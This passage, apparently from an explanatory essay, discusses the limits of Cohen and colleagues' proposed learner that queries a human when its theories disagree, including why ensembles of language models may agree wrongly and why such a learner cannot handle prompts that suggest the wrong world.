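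No version of the learner exists for large language models, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody knows how to approximate it with a reasonable amount of computing. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the list of theories, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If none of the models has learned that the public might panic, they will all predict calm, and their agreement won't trigger a query.

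The learner also does nothing about prompts that suggest the wrong world. If every theory on its list implies that the signal report is the opening of a novel, the learner will write the novel without asking anyone. It also needs someone who can answer its questions. The astronomer can decide what she would do about a confirmed signal, but no one has seen how the public reacts to one, so a predictor built on the same principle would have to leave that part of the report blank.
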